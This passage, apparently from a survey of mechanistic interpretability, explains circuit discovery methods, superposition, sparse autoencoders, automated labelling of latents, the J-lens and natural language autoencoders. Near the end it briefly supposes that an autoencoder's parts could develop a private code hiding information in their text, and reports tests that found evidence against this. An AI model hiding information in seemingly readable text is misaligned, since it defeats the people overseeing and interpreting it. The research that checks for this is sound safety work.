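where *s* is the fraction of edges removed, *t* is a target that rises during training, and the λ values adjust to keep the pressure on. Afterwards, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask value into a decision to keep or remove the edge. Masks on edges alone had trouble removing enough of the graph, so the researchers added a second mask on each node, which can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

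Since all the masks train together, the value of one edge can depend on which others remain. ACDC accounts for this dependence only in a fixed order, and EAP does not account for it at all. The method needs a training run for every behaviour and a lot of memory. An ordinary transformer stores one running sum in the residual stream, but here each node needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every earlier output separately.

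Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B and found one circuit for logic problems posed as instructions and another for logic problems posed through worked examples. Each circuit used at most 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,500, and each also worked well in the other setting. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges.

A flexible search may also find a subgraph that reproduces the model's outputs without being the mechanism the model uses. Conmy and colleagues ran an older method, which learns masks over whole components, on networks with reset weights, which had no trained circuit to find. The method could still partly fit the target outputs, most clearly when it replaced the removed parts with zeros. Edge pruning wasn't part of that experiment, but it optimises a similar objective over many more masks. Testing on new prompts, as Bhaskar and colleagues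 do, guards against overfitting to the prompts used in the search, but it can't rule out a circuit that gives the right outputs through a different mechanism.

### From scores to a circuit

ACDC and edge pruning return a circuit directly, whereas EAP, EAP-IG and RelP return only edge scores. The simplest ways to turn these scores into a circuit are to keep every edge above a threshold or the *k* highest-scoring edges. Ranking by absolute score keeps edges that work against the behaviour, while ranking by signed score discards them. Discarding them often produces a circuit that performs better but describes the model less completely.

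High-scoring edges also don't necessarily connect. If a head's outgoing edge is selected but none of its incoming edges are, the head receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeatedly delete nodes that have no incoming or no outgoing edges. On subject-verb agreement, this deleted EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely and shrank a 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. EAP had also given a low score to an edge the behaviour needs, the one from the input to the first MLP block. Selecting edges greedily gave them more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges, but it didn't prevent this failure.

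How well methods rank against each other can depend on the size of the circuits compared. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cut EAP-IG's circuits to the size of ACDC's. In models above 160 million parameters, the trimmed circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. The result shows that ACDC finds better small circuits, but it is weaker evidence about larger ones, because EAP-IG might have done much better with more edges.

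### One circuit for many prompts

An edge can matter on one prompt but not on another. Researchers usually average each edge's score over all prompts and then choose a single circuit, rather than finding a circuit for each prompt and merging the results. They often choose the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of at least 80% on new prompts. ACDC and edge pruning also return one circuit per task, because ACDC averages the KL divergence over the prompts at each test and edge pruning trains one mask for the whole dataset.

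Averaging an edge's scores across prompts hides differences between the prompts. If an edge scores +1 on half of them and −1 on the other half, its signed average is 0. If it scores 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, and it may be left out of the circuit even though those 5% depend on it.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a dataset contains two mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and "entity binding" prompts. In one such prompt, box D holds a key and box C a rose, and the model has to name the object in box D. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each task alone and with the mixture. All circuits contained the top 5% of edges:

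| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for entity binding. So a circuit's high faithfulness isn't evidence that the model uses a single mechanism. A circuit with 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges has about 50,000, which is enough to contain several mechanisms.

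The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The 7 pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 are ambiguous, because one variant's circuit may contain the other's plus some extra steps.

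### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and then running an existing discovery method on each group. For each prompt, they compute EAP-IG edge scores, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and compress these marks to 20 numbers. They then group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, without telling it which task or variant each prompt came from.

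When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the method also separated the variants in the 7 clearest pairs, with 87–100% of prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits from these groups separated the variants less clearly, with different circuits explaining different variants in 4 of the 7 pairs and a weaker version of this pattern in one more. Random groups produced the pattern in 2 pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping wasn't consistently better than chance.

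In the tests within a task, the researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to form, because its automatic choice split the prompts too finely. Someone studying a new behaviour wouldn't know that number. The method is useful for suggesting that a dataset may contain several mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses. Errors in the EAP-IG scores carry over into the groups, so the groups still have to be confirmed with patching experiments.

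### Toolkits and learned search

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs that provides thirteen discovery algorithms through one interface. It can build pairs of clean and corrupted prompts from a spreadsheet, and by default it drops pairs whose token counts differ. Two of the algorithms need no corrupted prompts, which helps when a behaviour has no natural corrupted prompt.

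The developers ran six of the algorithms on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Including evaluation, EAP took 66 seconds and ACDC took 3,322. EAP and its two variants recovered the full behaviour when the developers patched everything outside the circuit, and their top 15 components included 9 or 10 of the 15 reference heads. ACDC recovered only 21% of the behaviour. Seth and colleagues attribute this to their protocol, which forced ACDC's set of edges into a fixed number of components. This comparison disadvantaged ACDC, just as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had disadvantaged EAP-IG. Another algorithm, CD-T, recovered 89%, but its top components were mostly MLP blocks and included none of the reference heads.

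Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small network that chooses actions, to search for circuits. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. The policy then removes edges in batches, or all of a component's outgoing edges at once, until it chooses to stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks but falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

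The frozen policy also found circuits for seven behaviours that weren't in its training, with between 480 and 1,175 edges. Further training on each behaviour made these circuits smaller. At the same size, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as the top EAP-IG edges on nine of ten behaviours, so it had learned to do more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. ACDC still found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of the ten. The policy doesn't yet save computation either. One search takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC needs, but the original training took about 600,000 and the further training adds about 40,000 for each new behaviour.

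## Sparse autoencoders and the features they extract

The nodes in most of the circuits described so far are attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, any of which can handle several unrelated features at once. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split these mixed activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because models have too few dimensions for their features. A residual stream with 2,048 coordinates has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, and a model may have to represent far more features than that. But high-dimensional spaces contain many more directions that are *almost* at right angles, so a model can represent each feature with its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm when features are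 sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, checked whether training actually produces this arrangement. Their toy network squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to recover the list:

*h = Wx*

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *h* by *Wᵀ* takes its dot product with every direction, *b* is a learned bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on important features.

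Suppose three features share a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and *b* is zero. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with size 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct values, 2, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with size 1, each contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the other's, so each comes back as 0.5. If all three are active with size 1, they cancel out and all three readings are 0.

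How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, then when one is active, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other two is too. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the chance is about 2%. The ReLU is also essential, because without it even a single active feature would produce false readings of −1 for the other two. In a purely linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

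A network trained with 20 features and five dimensions represented only the five most important features when all of them were dense. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When there were many equally important features, their directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of a dimension by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. For each feature in a triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together fill two dimensions.

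This shows that a network can learn superposition, but it doesn't show that language models rely on it. The researchers built sparse features into their data, and they say it's very unclear how far the results generalise. Neurons can become polysemantic for another reason. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two features. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models with cleanly interpretable neurons, they decided to decompose existing models instead. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition explains, and in 2026 some challenged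 the hypothesis itself.

### What an SAE computes

In the toy network the experimenters know the true features. In a language model they see only the activation vectors, and an SAE has to infer a set of directions from them. The version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) has an encoder and a decoder:

*fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)*

*x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F*

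Here *x* is the activation vector and *fᵢ* is the activation of latent *i*. The encoder vector *eᵢ* determines when the latent fires, the decoder vector *dᵢ* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction *x̂*, and *aᵢ* and *c* are learned biases. *F* is the number of latents, or the width of the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and so keeps most of them at zero. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every *fᵢ* and lengthening every *dᵢ*.

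To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one place in the model, and fit the SAE to them by gradient descent. The language model's weights stay fixed, and nobody labels the data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the latents seem sharper. Training doesn't use a latent's effect on the model's output, so researchers can later use that effect as a partly independent check.

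The number λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Raising it leaves fewer active latents to interpret on each token but makes the reconstruction worse. Lowering it does the opposite, and if enough latents can be active at once, many unrelated sets of directions will reconstruct the activations well. The choice of one dictionary over another therefore depends mostly on sparsity. It is only an assumption that the sparsest description is also the one the model uses.

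More powerful algorithms than SAEs exist for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues were concerned that they might recover features the model can't read from its activations. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP block, so it is less likely to recover such features.

### Repairing the sparsity rule

The L1 penalty increases with the size of each activation as well as the number of active latents, so it shrinks activations below their true values. For example, if the true activation is 2 along a decoder direction of length 1, the SAE minimises (2 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *f* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's activation is 1.8.

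TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and instead keep the *k* largest latent activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the sparsity directly, without shrinking the remaining activations. But every token gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated it is.

BatchTopK relaxes the limit of *k* active latents per token by applying it across a whole batch. With 1,000 tokens and *k* = 64, it keeps the 64,000 largest activations in the batch, so one token might use 100 latents and another 30. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking, because otherwise a token's active latents would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

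JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can also suppress weak false signals, but only with a negative bias that lowers the strong signals too. With a bias of −0.5, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 but 2 becomes 1.5, whereas a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves the 2 unchanged. The sparsity penalty can then count active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, but a count has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one.

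Wide dictionaries tend to replace general latents with narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs address this by nesting several dictionaries inside each other. For example, the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000 might each have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and training minimises the sum of their errors. The first group therefore has to represent general features without relying on more specialised latents, though overall reconstruction is usually somewhat worse.

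### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE is trained on activations from one place in the model. But a feature written to the residual stream in layer 5 may still be there in layer 15, and separate SAEs for the two layers would each learn their own latent for it. Researchers would then have to work out which latents match.

A crosscoder shares one set of latents among several layers. In the basic design, the encoder sums contributions from all the layers to get a single activation for each latent. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer, and the loss adds up the layers' reconstruction errors. The lengths of a latent's decoder vectors show which layers its direction is present in. A transcoder instead learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes.

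Researchers can compare two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, by running both on the same text and treating their activations like those from two layers of one model. A latent with long decoder vectors in both models may represent a shared feature. If its decoder vector is close to zero in one model, the feature may exist only in the other. This comparison can produce false differences, because an L1 penalty on decoder lengths can push a weak but real vector to zero.

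### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a model that people use.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results from SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent in the largest SAE fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other landmarks. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

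The training loss fell predictably as the researchers used more compute, but many of the added latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Bricken and colleagues had reduced this problem in their small model by periodically resetting dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

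Researchers outside the large companies can now use open dictionaries for many open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and testing latents, lists Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, Alibaba's Qwen Scope, and Llama Scope from Fudan University. It also lists SAEs, several of them by individual researchers, for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

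The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. An SAE can lose information even if it has found the right directions. In the triangle, two active features of size 1 produce the vector *w₁ + w₂*. An SAE that encoded and decoded with the same three directions would assign each feature a value of 0.5 and reconstruct the vector at half its length.

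Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour the SAE preserves, because it weights each component of the activations by its size rather than by how much later layers use it. A more direct test is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

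A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, may contribute to the behavior a circuit is meant to explain. *Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore includes the error as its own node. This keeps the model's computation intact and lets researchers measure the error's effect, but they still don't know what information the node contains.

### Splitting and absorption

Widening a dictionary tends to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Even in their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics. These distinctions help predict the next word. For example, a latent for "the" in materials science raises the logits of "magnetic" and "coupling".

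Splitting is not necessarily an error, since a model could represent both "the" in general and "the" in physics. But it makes the number of latents for a concept depend partly on the width the researchers chose, so that number isn't a count of the model's features.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Both are active on the word "short", so an SAE with one latent for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the latent for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the penalty falls to √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the general latent fires on other words that start with S but not on "short". TopK also favours this dictionary, because the combined latent uses one of the *k* places instead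 of two.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in latents that seemed to detect first letters. One latent activated on words that start with S but not on "short", where a more specific latent activated instead. Reading only the texts that activate the general latent most strongly would not reveal this gap. The gap is a serious problem if the latent is meant to be a detector, because the missing cases don't look like random noise and a larger dictionary may add more of them. A Matryoshka SAE makes this less likely because its first group of latents has to reconstruct "short" without the specialised latents.

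### Concepts on curves and surfaces

An SAE latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction. This suits a property that varies in degree, but a model may arrange the days of the week in a circle because they form a cycle, and a circle needs two dimensions.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model text wrapped at a fixed width, where it has to predict when the next word won't fit. In one example, the limit was 50 characters, the line already had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out how long the line is.

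In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, the researchers found ten that track the number of characters so far. Each fires over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and about two are active at most counts. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each decoder direction.

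A linear probe predicted the character count very well (R² = 0.985), but this does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. A line would need a noticeable gap between 41 and 42 characters and equally large gaps all the way to 150, so the vectors for high counts would have to be very long. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with shorter vectors than a line and fewer dimensions than one per count.

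The model also uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the average activation for the current count with the average for another count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. They also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product between the two then becomes large as the line approaches its limit.

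Describing this one rotation through latents splits it into many separate interactions between latents for counts and latents for widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". They found the mechanism through the latents after making little progress with patching and probing, and they don't conclude that the latents were wrong. They could describe the geometry because they knew which variable to measure, which nobody knows for most concepts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, found latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, though automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

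Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether this is typical of SAEs. The team, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes several ways a dictionary could represent a curved concept. In compact capture, a small group of latents acts as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each part of the curve has its own latents. In dilution, which falls between the two, many partly redundant latents overlap along the curve.

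Researchers first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. The researchers then trained standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, these SAEs diluted concepts such as colours, temperatures and years: reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the concept occupied. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade.

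Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splitting one structure across many latents. Goodfire's researchers found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE spread it over 23 latents, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", legal party names and the sides of triangles. None of these labels is about rhyme, so a researcher who looked at the latents one by one would probably have decided that they were unrelated.

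Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover such curves by grouping latents by which ones fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires. Some groups represented known concepts such as temperature and colour, and one represented a new concept, measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions worked much worse, but the comparison used only the top three latents for each of three concepts. The researchers call their method a workaround.

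Curved concepts could also plausibly explain other weaknesses of SAEs, such as dictionaries that differ between training runs and unreliable steering with single latents. Two dictionaries could divide the same curve at different points, and pushing along one direction could move an activation off the curve. Goodfire demonstrated the second problem in a small model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Moving the activation along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line produced garbled images. This supports the explanation for steering, but it doesn't show that most failures of SAEs in language models have the same cause.

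## Describing internal states in words

Latents come out of training without names, and a dictionary with millions of them is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for SAE latents:

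1. Run the model on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each latent activates.
2. Pick excerpts that activate one latent. They used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
3. Ask a language model, the explainer, what the excerpts have in common.
4. Give its description to a scorer, also a language model, and test whether the description helps it predict where the latent activates in other texts.

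One latent activates on "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The labels depend heavily on the text in step 1. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%. Short excerpts also make it harder to label any latent that tracks something over a long passage.

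### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues scored explanations of neurons by simulation. GPT-4 read an explanation and a text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI acknowledged when announcing the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. The Decoder reported that the method also worked less well on larger models. Some scores may be low because the neuron is polysemantic and has no short correct description.

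Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a yes/no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which ones fit the label. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 activating texts and 40 of 100 others. It is right about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, so

*balanced accuracy = (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75*

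where guessing would give 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the AUC instead, the chance that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random other one, with ties counting as half. For yes/no answers the two numbers are the same.

Despite its score of 0.75, this label would be a poor way to search for activating texts, because they are so rare. Paulo and colleagues note that a latent typically activates on less than 0.01% of contexts. If 100 texts in a million activated the latent, the label would flag 90 of them and about 400,000 others, so only about one flagged text in 4,400 would activate it. Random comparison texts can also make a label look too good. If a latent responds only to tennis, the label "sports" will still do well against random texts, because few of them are about any sport.

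Fuzzing works like detection but on single tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. Comparing the two scores can be useful because a label can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a latent activates on "the" only in mathematics, the label "the word *the*" could do well on fuzzing, since the correct marks are all on "the", but it would do badly on detection, because most other English texts also contain the word.

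The scores also depend on the set-up, which can vary between studies. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, uses 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per latent and shows the scorer five at a time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline, so it makes little sense to compare two dictionaries if their labels went through different pipelines. Even a high score doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's own features, because randomised SAEs have matched trained ones on interpretability scores.

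All of these scores describe a latent by the texts that activate it, which suits some latents badly. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple property in common, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They change the latent's activation while the model writes, and then measure how much more likely the scorer finds the label after reading the result:

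*score = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text)]*

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, an effect that is very easy to describe. Interventions are therefore compared only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

### What the strongest activations hide

The easiest way to pick excerpts is to take the ones that activate a latent most. Paulo and colleagues found that this often gives concise, specific labels that describe those excerpts accurately but miss much of the other text that activates it.

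Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 texts. The top 40 all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but only 300 of the other 960 do, and the rest are about other bridges and landmarks. An explainer shown only the top 40 will label the latent "the Golden Gate Bridge". If the label is also scored only on top texts, it matches all of them, but on the full set it matches 340 of 1,000. Assuming no false alarms, the same label has a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on the top texts and 0.67 on the full set.

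A label that fits only a latent's strongest activations isn't necessarily wrong. The weak activations could be noise, or they could be too small to affect the model's output, and only an intervention can show which. But a researcher who never looks at the weak activations can't tell a latent for one bridge from a latent for landmarks. When the examples are sampled evenly from strong and weak activations, the explainer may instead produce a description too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues report both problems.

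### Reading activations through the vocabulary

A label summarises what one latent responds to across many texts. To read what a model represents at one position in one text, a researcher would have to combine the labels of all the latents active there, possibly hundreds. Other methods turn the whole activation vector into words.

The oldest of these is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream in the middle of the model and applies the final unembedding, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

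*logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))*

Here *h* is the activation vector, *U* the unembedding matrix and *norm* the final normalisation. The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. This works reasonably well in late layers, since each layer only adds to the stream. In early layers it mostly gives nonsense, because the model may represent a concept there along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction, but it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

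Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects the logit lens without training a predictor. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case it lists how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes per unit of a small change in each coordinate of the middle one. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, average these tables over 1,000 text sequences, and over the current and all later positions:

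*J = average of ∂(final stream at the same or a later position) / ∂(middle stream)*

*J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))*

If *J* leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to pick out words that an activation tends to make the model output, whatever the activation does in the current sentence. It also makes the lens miss an activation that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half.

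The researchers tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new hidden step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer did, which is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contained some "6".

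### The J-space

Usually no more than about 25 of the J-lens directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as all activations that can be built by adding together about that many directions or fewer, each with a positive weight. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, but it had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers tested this by building a vector for each hidden step without using the lens, then splitting it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part gave the intended answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so on 28%. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate for swapping the rest fell to 6%.

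The paper on the J-space compares it to the "global workspace", which one theory of human consciousness describes as a shared store that many processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't settle that question.

A word in the readout may have no role in the current task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its J-lens readout both when it was naming a famous author who wrote in that language and when it was just continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

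Information may also be present in the model when the word for it is missing from the readout. When the model continued a text with fixed line widths, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on line breaks.

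The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

Readers can also infer more than the words support. The researchers told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the readout anyway, and "damn" also appeared on 82% of trials. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may have noticed its failure and reacted with something like annoyance, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself, rather than the failure, could have produced the word.

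### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of tokens with full sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both initialised from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, inserted into a prompt in place of a word's embedding, and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and predicts the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as with an SAE, but the bottleneck is text.

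The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)*

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable, while the reconstructor keeps learning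 from the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the text means what it seems to mean, so the two parts could develop a private code in which, say, paragraph order carries information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the descriptions' bullet points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against such a code. Scores also improved during training on five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, though one rose only from 83% to 86%.

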